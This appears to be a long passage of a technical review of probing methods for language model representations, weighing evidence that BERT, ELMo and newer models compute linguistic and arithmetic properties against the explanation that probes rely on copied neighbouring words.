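| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
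| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it memorises random tags far better. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that receive all the vectors in a sentence and have to find the word that a given word depends on. In the control version, the answer for each word type is always the word itself, always the first word or always the last word of the sentence. The probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on this arbitrary task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

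Hewitt and Liang's error analysis includes a likely example of a probe working out a label itself. The large tagging probe tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake that the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe detected one sign that the word was plural and another that it was a name, and combined the two.

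All this is good evidence about how much probes can memorise. But control tasks cannot measure how much a probe relies on the neighbours, because the random tag depends only on the word itself. The toy embedding doesn't store the word's own identity, so a probe on it could do little better than guess the random tags, while scoring 100% on "preceded by a determiner". Its selectivity would be high even though the model had only copied the neighbouring words.

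The same problem affects a comparison of ELMo's layers. Linear probes tag slightly less accurately from the second layer than from the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but their selectivity is higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better because the word's identity is easier to read there. This is plausible, since an untrained LSTM reached 96.3% with a selectivity of only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer must rely on "emergent properties of the representation". However, the selectivity figures show only that the word itself is harder to recognise from the second layer. The probe might compensate by using copies of other words.

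Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are too unlike language. A real tagger has to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in each sentence, but in a control task the word always has the same tag. The best way to do a control task is to memorise the training words and guess the most frequent tag for all others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a different problem. Its probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

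Researchers still use selectivity to support claims about models. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) says that selectivity isolates the contribution of linguistic knowledge encoded by the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Neither conclusion follows if the probe can use copies of neighbouring words.

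A control can be more informative if it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from step-by-step reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which states will help the model solve the task when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, so they must have used something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

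The same design could test the hypothesis that a probe uses only the neighbouring words. A researcher could shuffle the labels among occurrences of the same word with the same neighbours. If a probe did clearly better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it would have to be using more than those words. It would be hard to find enough matching occurrences, especially if they had to share several words in each direction.

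### Baselines with and without context

Another of the four baselines gives each word type a fixed random vector instead of its embedding. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider this baseline weak for much the same reason as control tasks. Random vectors contain no information about the context, and they also lack the similarities between words that even word2vec captures, so they are easy to beat.

Static embeddings, such as BERT's layer 0, do contain those similarities. When Tenney and colleagues probed for grammatical relations, BERT's contextual embeddings scored 15 points higher than its static ones. But contextual embeddings also add copies of neighbouring words, and the toy embedding would likewise beat a static one by a wide margin at detecting a preceding determiner.

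Kunz and Kuhlmann regard untrained contextual encoders as stronger baselines, because they too mix each word with its context. Tenney and colleagues built one by replacing all of ELMo's weights above the static layer with random ones. It did significantly better than the static embeddings, but overall the learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement over them.

Comparing a trained encoder with an untrained one can reject the context-only hypothesis only if the untrained encoder contains everything the trained one does except the linguistic property. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that we cannot assume this. Training may make a network compress the context better, keep different parts of it, or add features that help with the task but are unrelated to the property. In Kim's small transformer, for instance, probes could recover the previous token far better after training than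 before. A trained transformer might therefore beat an untrained one because it copies neighbouring tokens better. The comparison is more convincing for LSTMs, because Zhang and Bowman found that neighbouring words were easier to identify in them before training, at least when those words were moderately common.

Tenney and colleagues also tried another baseline, besides the four, that comes much closer to testing the hypothesis. They gave the probe the static vectors of the neighbouring words through an extra layer, trained with the rest of the probe. With one word on each side, this closed 72% of the average gap between static embeddings and full ELMo. With two, it closed 79%, and it matched ELMo at labelling phrases as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on. They put the share of the gap closed at 80–90% for parts of speech, grammatical relations and the main semantic roles (who did what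 to whom).

A few neighbouring words are thus enough to produce most of the improvement that had seemed to show that ELMo encodes syntax, though this doesn't prove that probes on ELMo use copies of those words. For another task, classifying how two things relate in the real world, Tenney and colleagues gave the probe the words of the sentence without their order. This produced more than 70% of ELMo's improvement, since a single word like "caused" often indicates the relation.

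The rest of the gap is harder to explain by neighbouring words. The scores of probes given neighbours' static vectors fell rapidly as the distance between two grammatically related words grew. ELMo's score was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words. Kunz and Kuhlmann could use ELMo's embeddings to identify words three places away only 13% of the time, so exact copies of distant words are an unlikely explanation. The embeddings might still contain some of those words' features, such as whether a noun is plural.

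### Restricting the probe and its training data

If baselines cannot settle the matter, a researcher might limit what the probe can learn. A weak probe, or one trained on few examples, should succeed only if the property is already easy to read. Kunz and Kuhlmann looked for a basis for this in learning theory but found only rules of thumb for choosing dataset size. They found no proof that a given probe with a given number of examples is too weak to learn a task by itself.

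Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested restrictions on about 5,000 grammatical relations from 400 English sentences. In one task, the probe received two related words and had to name the relation. In the other, it had to decide whether one word was the head of the other, meaning the word that the other directly depends on. They reduced the probe's hidden layer from 64 units to one and, separately, its training data from 4,096 examples to 64.

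BERT's contextual embeddings had little or no lead over its static layer when the probe was most restricted. On naming relations, the static layer did better than layer 6, the best contextual layer, with up to 1,024 training examples, and on detecting heads it did better with up to 512. Layer 6 did better only with more data. With very few hidden units, the two layers differed little. If BERT had encoded the relations in an easily readable form, the contextual embeddings should have had their biggest lead under these restrictions.

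An informal look at the errors showed that probes on the static layer were faster to learn the simplest relations, such as the one between a noun and its determiner. A probe can learn this relation by recognising "the", and the static layer encodes the word itself most clearly. So the results at the low end may mostly reflect how quickly a probe learns to recognise common words. Because a lead in a restricted setting can come from such simple clues, these results don't show that layer 6 lacks grammatical structure.

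With all the training data, the probe named 85.74% of relations correctly from ELMo's first contextual layer, 82.64% from its second and 72.73% from its static layer. The first contextual layer also did better than the static layer with every smaller amount of data. But ELMo's static vectors are half as long as its contextual ones, and this affected the comparison when there was little training data. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each static vector to a copy of itself, the static layer did better than the first contextual layer with up to 2,048 examples. Its accuracy with all the data barely changed (72.91%).

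The copy adds no information, so it must have changed how fast the probe learned. Each training step now adjusts two weights for every number, which probably moves the probe's output about twice as far. Comparisons of layers or models that use small amounts of data therefore also have to match the size of the vectors.

Hewitt and Liang had viewed restrictions more favourably, because a smaller hidden layer or less training data made their tagging probes more selective. The two results are compatible because the baselines differ. Their baseline was a control task with random tags, which take many examples and a lot of capacity to memorise, so restrictions lower accuracy most on that task. The other baseline was static embeddings, which make the easiest real relations quick to learn, so restrictions favour them.

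Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend plotting accuracy over a range of restrictions to estimate how easy a task is to learn from the embeddings. Voita and Titov proposed description length, which gives a similar estimate as a single number, and found that it removes the need to tune the probe's size against control tasks. Neither method shows whether a task is easy because the model has computed the property or because the probe can infer the answer from a neighbouring word.

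### Why simple tasks peak in lower layers

Comparing layers gives striking evidence that models compute linguistic structure. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) probed all of BERT's layers on eight tasks. The order in which the layers mattered resembled the stages of older language-processing software, from parts of speech to grammar, then to names and semantic roles, and finally to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order would be very unlikely if BERT had no linguistic structure.

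One of the study's measures is the expected layer. Researchers train a probe on layers 0 to l together, for each l in turn, and credit layer l with the improvement Δ(l) over the probe without it. The expected layer is the average of the layers, weighted by these improvements:

E = Σ l × Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

If a score rises from 80 to 90 with layer 1, to 94 with layer 2 and to 95 with layer 3, the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 1.4.

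Kunz and Kuhlmann offer another explanation for the order. To tag parts of speech, a probe mostly needs the word and its direct neighbours, which are easiest to identify in BERT's layers 2 and 3. Parsing and semantic tasks need a broader context, and words two or three places away are easiest to identify around layers 5 and 6. Probes that used only copied words would therefore produce the same order.

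The explanation fits BERT fairly well, but ELMo is a problem for it. In the neighbouring-word experiment, neighbours at every distance were easiest to identify from ELMo's first contextual layer, yet Peters and colleagues found that word senses are easier to predict from the second. The second layer's advantage in predicting senses must therefore come from something other than how easily neighbouring words can be identified from it.

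In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested whether context length, the distance between the first and last tokens that a label concerns, could account for the order in which BERT processes tasks. For four of the seven tasks, including grammatical relations and coreference, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

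Differences in context length can reverse a comparison between tasks. At every context length, grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than names. But if all the relations span nine or more tokens and all the names span three to five, relations appear to come later. By varying the lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks.

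The order thus partly reflects how far apart the relevant words are, as the context-only hypothesis would suggest, but the tasks still differed when the lengths were equal. The measure of distance is also rough. For a name, it is the length of the name itself, although the words that show whether "Washington" is a person or a city may be further away.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, looked at where new information first becomes available. For each layer, they compared a probe on that layer and the one below with a probe on the one below alone:

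gain(i) = Acc([layer i; layer i−1]) − Acc(layer i−1)

The study used seven BERT models, each for a different language, and two pairs of tasks. The first pair was tagging words used as their most common part of speech and tagging words used as a different one. The second pair was finding a word's head and finding the head of that head. In "old dogs sleep", the head of "old" is "dogs", and the head of "dogs" is "sleep".

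Overall accuracy tended to peak in the middle layers, as in earlier studies, but most of the gains came much earlier. On average, the first three layers contributed about 76% of the total gain for both tagging tasks, 67% for heads and 61% for heads of heads. The harder syntactic task gained somewhat later, as the pipeline idea predicts, but the harder tagging task had its largest gain earlier than the easier one, on average at layer 1.3 compared with 2.1.

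Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most important features are "surprisingly shallow", since the biggest gain comes when the model first has access to the context. Copying information from neighbouring words would produce this pattern, but so would working out simple grammar early. The results also varied a lot between models. Layer 1 contributed 47% of the gain for heads in the Czech model and none of it in the Hebrew and Turkish models.

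Other work has found the order less clear-cut. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a roughly similar pipeline in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but with reservations after a closer look at part-of-speech tagging. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence for separate stages and found it inconclusive. They still think that BERT's structure is linguistically grounded, but that layers alone cannot explain it. They found other, stronger regularities using a probe that also takes into account token positions and training rounds.

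In newer models, probing accuracy for at least one basic property, inflection, has no clear peak across layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Linear probes identified the dictionary form best in the earliest layers and worse in later ones. For most languages, they identified the inflection with 90–100% accuracy at every layer. Since the form of a word like "walked" largely shows its inflection, neighbouring words probably matter little for this task.

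### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that BERT's embeddings preserve only the nearest words well. Kunz and Kuhlmann could identify words two or three places away less than a quarter of the time, which seems far too little for parsing a sentence.

However, the baseline with one static vector on each side shows that many labels need only the direct neighbours. A few common words can also be very informative, and the average accuracy does not measure how reliably an embedding preserves "that" or "to". The objection is stronger for long-distance relations. Klafka and Ettinger found the subject's number in the vectors of words with no grammatical relation to it, so a probe may be able to use features of distant words. But the original hypothesis is about the identity of neighbouring words, so a defender who appeals to features has abandoned it. It is also less clear that a plural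 feature several words away from its noun is merely a copy.

A more fundamental objection is that the hypothesis may be impossible to reject. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves doubt that an adequate baseline exists as long as nobody fully understands the model. Moreover, BERT computes everything from the words of the text and their positions, so a critic could always describe any property it computes as information about those words.

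Researchers can reject this hypothesis one case at a time if they specify which neighbouring words it covers. For example, "will" is the main auxiliary in "the dogs will chase the cat" but not in "the cat the dogs will chase can sleep", and it stands between "dogs" and "chase" in both. A probe that uses only the word and its direct neighbours must give the same answer for both sentences, so a probe that gets both right must use something else. That could still be the word after "chase", which is "the" in the first sentence and "can" in the second, so a thorough test would have to match more of the context. Several experiments similarly separate a word's neighbours from the property being probed. No single experiment can rule out every shortcut, but the same is true of tests of most hypotheses about neural networks.

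Kunz and Kuhlmann object that nobody has defined the difference between learning a task and extracting structure from dense embeddings, yet their own hypothesis seems to need that difference. When a probe gives a negative weight to "the previous word was 'that'", the embedding supplies the information about the previous word and the probe supplies the weight, so it is unclear whether the probe is learning or extracting. Pimentel and colleagues deny that there is a difference, and Kunz and Kuhlmann agree that restricted probes can so far only measure how easy a task is to learn.

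The hypothesis doesn't need a general definition of "extracting", though. The toy model clearly copied two words, and the probe computed the property from them. Whether BERT or Llama computed the property itself is a question that has an answer even if "extracting" remains vague.

The argument is a valid criticism of how researchers interpret probes, because a probe that uses copied neighbours can beat all four baselines, and nobody has shown that a linear probe or a small training set would prevent this. It is much less certain that the hypothesis describes what probes do. It is most plausible for parts of speech, phrase labels and relations between adjacent words, where a few neighbours account for most of ELMo's improvement, and least plausible for relations across many words. Kunz and Kuhlmann end by proposing only that embeddings be regarded as containing features that are more or less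 helpful for learning a task.

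## Experiments that separate a computed property from remembered words

A probe that infers its answer from remembered words should fail where those words don't determine the answer, while a probe that reads a computed property should still succeed. Researchers have looked for such cases in arithmetic, grammar and object naming. Others have changed the embeddings to find out which information the model uses.

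### When a sum becomes readable

Arithmetic is convenient because the inputs are clear, and so is what the model has to compute from them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, additions such as "327+471=". They probed its embedding of the equals sign, from which the model predicts the first digit of its answer. They trained the probes to predict the hundreds digit of the correct sum.

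Gemma gets only about 1% of such additions wrong, but Sun and colleagues chose 800 examples so that about half had wrong answers. They trained the probes on 70% of these examples. The probes' accuracy rose steadily with depth, and three types of probe, including one with 512 hidden units, passed 90% in the last few layers. Since Gemma was wrong on half the examples, these three must have been right at least 80% of the time even when it was about to write a wrong digit, so they can't simply have been predicting the model's next token.

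The probes might still have done the addition themselves. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes with 512 hidden units to recover the six digits of the two operands from layer 5. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 100% across the digits. If the errors were independent, all six digits would be right about 78% of the time. A probe that could add should therefore have predicted the hundreds digit of the sum fairly well from layer 5, probably more than 78% of the time, since a mistake in the ones digit rarely changes it. But the probes predicted the sum accurately only in much deeper layers.

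This argument assumes that adding is equally hard for a probe at every layer. But the probe has to learn addition from 560 examples, and how hard that is depends on how the embedding stores the operands. Suppose layer 5 has a separate code for each digit, while a later layer stores 327 and 421 as the magnitudes 3.27 and 4.21. A linear probe on the later layer can add them to get 7.48, subtract 0.5 and round the result to 7, the correct hundreds digit. The probe would have done the addition, and the model would only have stored the operands in a more convenient form.

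One of Sun and colleagues' results counts against this simple version. They also tried a probe that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and rounds it to the nearest whole number, and it did badly at every layer. The later layers could still store the operands in another form that lets a more flexible probe work out the sum. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial and noisy information about the result. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) describes a case where the probe probably computed part of the answer. In small models trained on arithmetic, an early pattern in the probes' results did not last into layer 3, and the paper concludes that the probe was "partially solving the task itself".

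The comparison of layers also relies on failed probes, since it treats the early probes' poor results as a sign that the sum was not there yet. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found that a probe can fail even when the embeddings contain the information it is looking for. Merin made 137 sets of ten word problems, each set identical except for one digit, and ran them through four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Subtracting a set's average embedding from each of its ten embeddings leaves only the differences that the digit caused. A probe given these differences at the last token of the prompt identified the digit 79–97% of the time, averaged over layers. An ordinary probe, which receives one prompt at a time, was right 12–27% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. Even with 45,000 training questions, the ordinary probe's best result was 52%.

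So the digit was present, but an ordinary probe could hardly detect it because the differences between problems were much larger. This difficulty mostly disappears when the prompts differ only in their numbers. With prompts such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe identified both operands 96–100% of the time. Sun and colleagues used prompts of this kind, so their early failures are more informative than failures on varied text would be.

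### The same words in different roles

For grammar, one way to separate the two explanations is to keep a sentence's words and swap their roles. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn’t care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) trained probes to tell whether a noun is the subject or object of its verb, and tested them on sentences like "The onion chopped the chef".

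Papadimitriou and colleagues used the smaller BERT and GPT-2, with a separate probe for each of the 12 layers, for layer 0 and for the static embeddings. Each probe had 64 hidden units and was trained on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary text. In such text, the noun alone often indicates its role, since chefs are more likely than onions to chop things. The researchers therefore called a noun prototypical if the probe on static embeddings predicted its role correctly.

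For prototypical nouns, accuracy was high from layer 0 to layer 12. For the others, the probes mostly predicted the noun's usual role in the early layers and became accurate only after the middle layers. Most nouns are prototypical, so the average accuracy over all nouns is high at every layer and does not show this change.

They then automatically swapped subjects and objects in sentences from the corpus, which produced oddities such as "A hand raises her girl". The original and the swapped sentence contain the same words, so a probe that knows only which words are present must give "onion" the same role in both. In the higher layers of both models, the probes classified the nouns correctly in both versions with high accuracy. (The paper shows this as curves and gives no percentages.)

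This rules out guessing from the noun or from the set of words in the sentence, but a probe could still use neighbouring words. "Chopped" stands two places before "onion" in "The chef chopped the onion" and right after it in "The onion chopped the chef". If BERT's vector for "onion" records the verb's position, a probe can learn that a noun with a verb right after it is usually a subject. GPT-2's vector for "onion" in the swapped sentence can't contain "chopped", which comes later, but a probe could use the absence of an earlier verb.

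As a control, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had scrambled, moving no word more than two places. These probes did little better than chance on non-prototypical nouns, so the original probes' success can't be due to a rule like "subjects come early". However, scrambling also changes which words are next to each other, so a probe that relied on neighbours would have failed too.

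Comparing layers gives better evidence that the probe isn't just recognising neighbouring words. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment, words up to two places away were easiest to identify from BERT's layers 2 to 6. A probe that only had to recognise a nearby verb should have done well in those layers, but the unusual roles became readable in later layers. This is fairly good evidence that BERT works out grammatical roles, though it combines two experiments with different data.

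A more direct test would keep the neighbours the same and change the role. Compare these two sentences:

- The waiter who knew the chef chopped the onion.
- The waiter knew the chef chopped the onion.

"Chef" is the object of "knew" in the first sentence and the subject of "chopped" in the second, but in both it stands between "knew the" and "chopped the". A probe that got both right would have to use information from beyond the two words on either side. That information could still be a trace of "who", three places earlier, so even this test would need variants with more words between "who" and "chef".

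### Test words with no label to memorise

Probes on trained and untrained networks often get surprisingly similar scores, which critics take as a sign that the probes learn the task themselves. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) argue in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* that the similarity is largely due to the test data.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 datasets covering ten tasks, from parts of speech to coreference, and found that many test items also occur in the training data. In one English dataset for parts of speech, about 90% of the test items had appeared in training with only one label. A probe can get these right by memorising the label, without using the context. They removed such items from the test data and compared trained and untrained versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

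On that dataset, a linear probe's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80% with trained BERT, and from about 63% to 26% with untrained BERT. The relative drop was larger with untrained BERT in 11 of the 17 datasets. Most of the exceptions were datasets with few memorisable items. But when the probe had to decide whether two words had a direct grammatical link, removing the memorisable items hardly widened the gap between trained and untrained BERT. After the removal, a linear probe got 67% right with trained BERT and 63% with untrained BERT on one dataset, and 64% and 63% on another. A probe with a hidden layer scored about seven points higher with trained BERT on both datasets.

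Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that simple probes can distinguish trained from untrained networks once the data is clean, and that more elaborate measures such as description length may be unnecessary. Their results show that memorised labels explain much of the untrained networks' success, but they don't show that the trained networks computed the missing labels.

Many of the remaining test words never occurred in the probe's training data. A probe can still often guess an unfamiliar adjective's part of speech from the word alone, because a trained model's static embedding of it resembles those of other adjectives, whereas a random vector would not. The filter also leaves the neighbouring words unchanged, and knowing that the previous word was "the" is especially useful for labelling an unfamiliar word. The filtered data would test the context-only hypothesis better with a baseline like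 Tenney and colleagues', which includes the neighbours' static vectors.

### A name that never appears in the text

If the right answer is a word missing from the model's input, the model's vector can't contain a copy of that word. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, used this to test whether models form a representation of an object's name from a description. The test covered 200 objects and three small models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini.

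Each prompt gave a description and ended with "This object is called". Cárdenas Piepereit took the vector for "called" and compared it with vectors from the same phrase followed by a name. There were 11 candidate names: the right one and ten others of similar familiarity and length. The score was 1 if the right name's vector was the most similar, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third and so on. Chance is therefore

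(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) / 11 ≈ 0.27

At the best layer, the average score was 0.73–0.76 for Qwen, 0.88–0.90 for SmolLM2 and 0.87–0.91 for Phi-3, depending on whether the prompt used a new description, a paraphrase or a dictionary definition. The method compares vectors directly instead of training a probe, so the scores can't come from a probe learning to infer names from words in the descriptions.

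The controls address several simpler explanations. A text search found no object's name in its new description or paraphrase, and only one of the 177 dictionary definitions contained the object's name. Averages of the description's static embeddings did significantly worse than the contextual vectors.

Other ways of finding the name were much less successful in the middle layers. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the vector into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue, the right name's score stayed close to chance (0.29–0.35 at best). Another experiment inserted the vector for "called" into a naming prompt without a real description. Halfway through the network, this multiplied the probability of the right name by at most 1.16 compared with vectors from other objects' descriptions, and did not raise it at all compared with a vector from a closely related object's description. Three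 quarters of the way through, it multiplied the probability by about 2 in Qwen and SmolLM2 and by about 70 in Phi-3.

In the last layers, the name has to be present whenever the model is about to write it correctly, as SmolLM2 and Phi-3 could for about 70% of the objects. Evidence on whether the models form the name earlier comes mainly from the similarity scores, which might partly reflect loose association. Words like "spout" and "boil" suggest "kettle", and a vector that combines them could end up near "kettle" without the model having identified the object. Averaging static embeddings only partly controls for this, because the model can weight the words better than an average does. The study did not include scrambled descriptions, which would be a useful further control. It also used descriptions written by AI agents, and its results may not hold for larger models.

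### Removing a property from the embedding

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore removes a property from an embedding and measures how much worse the model then does at the task it was trained on.

They first train a linear probe for the property. If the probe's score is the weighted sum w·h of the embedding h, they subtract the part of h that points along w:

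h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The probe's score is now 1 − 1 = 0, and the same step gives a score of 0 for any other embedding. Other directions may still encode the property, so Elazar and colleagues train a new probe on the changed embeddings and repeat the step until a linear probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.

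They applied this to the last layer of the smaller BERT and passed the altered vectors to its output layer, which predicts the word at each position. With the words visible in the input, BERT normally gets 94.1% of them right. Since any change to a vector can lower accuracy, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

The random removal was a serious problem for some properties. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three properties. They then tried more precise methods, including mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, the difference between the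 average embedding of words with that label and the average of the rest.

The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after each removal.

| Property removed | Elazar and colleagues' method | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (41 labels) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed parts of speech (45 labels) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
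| Broad parts of speech (12 labels) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

Removing random directions with mean projection has almost no effect, so the drops come from the particular directions removed. LEACE, the other precise method, provably removes everything a linear probe could use, and it produced smaller drops in the same order. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered to about 97%. This is good evidence that BERT's output layer uses information closely related to these labels.

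Probes can easily detect some properties that make no difference to a model's predictions. Probes predicted whether a word begins or ends a phrase with 83–85% accuracy, yet BERT's predictions improved very slightly when Elazar and colleagues removed this information. Across the six properties they tested, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions. *Probing via Prompting* reached a similar conclusion about GPT-2 by removing the attention heads that mattered most for each property.

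The damage also depended on the kind of word. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to fill in blanks, removing information about broad parts of speech cut its accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "final" instead of "a". The removed information evidently helped BERT recognise where a function word belonged.

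Removing a property from a lower layer does not keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT could presumably recompute the parts of speech from what remained, including the words' identities.

### Why use and computation are different questions

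A model can use information that it has only copied. If a probe for main auxiliaries relies on the record of a preceding "that", removing the direction the probe uses also removes this record. If the model needed the record to predict the next word, its predictions get worse, even if it never identified the main auxiliary. Restoring performance with the correct labels doesn't show that the model identified the main auxiliary either, because the labels may make up for the lost record.

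Merin demonstrated the problem in Qwen2.5-7B with short arithmetic exercises, in which b is the sum or difference of two digits and a is the sum or difference of b and another digit. The model writes b first, then a. Merin took the embedding at the end of b's equation and replaced the part along the directions that encode b with the same part from another exercise. The model then wrote the other exercise's b in 30% of cases, which looks like evidence that it had already computed b and was using it.

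But that token is one of the two digits, and the directions for b partly overlap with those for the digit. When Merin excluded the overlap, the effect fell to 2%. Replacing only the directions for the digit changed the written b in 96% of cases. The model was clearly using the digit from this embedding, but Merin found hardly any sign that it was using a computed b.

Conversely, a model can work something out and not use it at the place where a probe finds it. Merin gave the same model prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", so the country never appears in the text. Replacing the country's directions in the embedding of the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of cases, which shows that the model uses the country there.

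The country was also readable from the last token of the prompt, with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 on. But replacing the country's directions there had no effect, and neither did replacing the whole embedding at any layer tested up to layer 20. Someone who intervened only at the last token could wrongly conclude that the model had not computed the country or did not use it.

Researchers also disagree about whether models compute intermediate results before writing out their reasoning. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models do not, partly because a probe read these results poorly at that stage. When Merin repeated their test with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe identified the intermediate result b before the written reasoning 64% of the time. That figure alone could suggest early computation, but Merin's tests could not settle whether the model had computed b by then.

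These experiments were more informative when the model had to answer directly. Merin replaced the whole embeddings of all five tokens between b's equation and the token just before the answer, at every layer. The answer changed to the one expected if these tokens stored b in only 0.2–0.3% of cases, compared with 88–90% when Merin replaced the embedding of one of b's input digits. So the five tokens do not pass on b by itself, even if a probe can read b from them. In another version of the test, about 8% of answers changed, so the tokens may weakly carry b combined with other numbers, or the answer itself.

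### Changing the operation but not the inputs

To test for computation, Merin changed what Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, had to work out while keeping the inputs the same. In each problem, a girl starts with *a* stickers. Someone gives her *b* more in half the problems and takes *b* away in the other half. She then uses *c* stickers, so the answer is either *a* + *b* − *c* or *a* − *b* − *c*. The model writes only the answer, never the intermediate result.

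The first step is to check whether a probe predicts a + b better from the embedding than from separate codes for the input digits. This is conditional probing with all the inputs as the baseline. If the probe does better with the embedding, the embedding contains more than separate copies of the digits, but any layer that mixes a and b nonlinearly can produce this result. Such mixing tends to make both a + b and a − b readable, whichever one the problem requires.

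Merin therefore measured whether the readable value changes with the operation. After subtracting what the inputs and the answer explain, let S₊(a+b) be the share of the remaining variation in the embeddings that a + b explains in the addition problems, and S₋(a+b) the same share in the subtraction problems. The score is

I = ½ { [S₊(a+b) − S₊(a−b)] + [S₋(a−b) − S₋(a+b)] }

If the model always favours sums, the two brackets cancel out. For the embedding just before the last digit of Ouro's answer, the result was

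I = ½ { [0.006 − 0.004] + [0.008 − 0.001] } = 0.0045

The values the problems actually required explained 0.007 on average, so the ratio is about 0.64. In 420 artificial datasets that contained only copies and generic mixtures of the inputs, the ratio never exceeded 0.19. Ouro's embedding therefore seems to contain something that depends on the operation as well as the numbers.

The effect is small, at less than 1% of the remaining variation, and it doesn't establish that Ouro first computed a + b. The last digit of a + b is also the last digit of the answer plus c, so Ouro could have reached the answer another way and then combined it with c. Replacing the directions for a + b changed the answer in only about 4% of cases, so the test also didn't show that Ouro uses the value.

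Merin's earlier version of the test, which compared probe accuracy, failed on a case with a known answer. It did not detect that Qwen2.5-7B had computed b just before the model wrote b. The embedding encoded the pair of digits so well that probes could predict even random functions of the pair with 99–100% accuracy, and they were not noticeably more accurate for the correct operation.

The table compares the designs by the explanation each one excludes and the most important one it leaves open.

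| Design | Example | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare when inputs and result become readable | Sun and colleagues | The probe can compute the result wherever it can read the inputs | Later layers store the inputs in a more convenient form |
| Swap the roles of two words | Papadimitriou and colleagues | The probe guesses from the noun or the set of words | The probe uses neighbouring words |
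| Remove test items with memorisable labels | Ray Choudhury and Kalra | The probe remembers each word's label | The probe uses similar words or neighbouring words |
| Look for a name that is not in the input | Cárdenas Piepereit | The embedding contains a copy of the name | The description's words are loosely associated with the name |
| Remove the property | Elazar and colleagues, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | The model does not use the removed information | The model uses copied words that indicate the property |
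| Change the operation but not the inputs | Merin | The embedding only copies or generically mixes the inputs | The value comes from the answer and another input |

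## Reading the input text back from current language models' activations

Researchers now use activations to study much more than grammar and arithmetic, such as which facts a model has learned, what kind of reasoning it is doing, or whether it has detected that it is being tested. Some train linear probes, while others pass the activations to a second language model and ask it questions in English. Unlike a restricted probe, a second model can draw conclusions from any words it recovers and add its own knowledge of the world.

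### Asking one model about another

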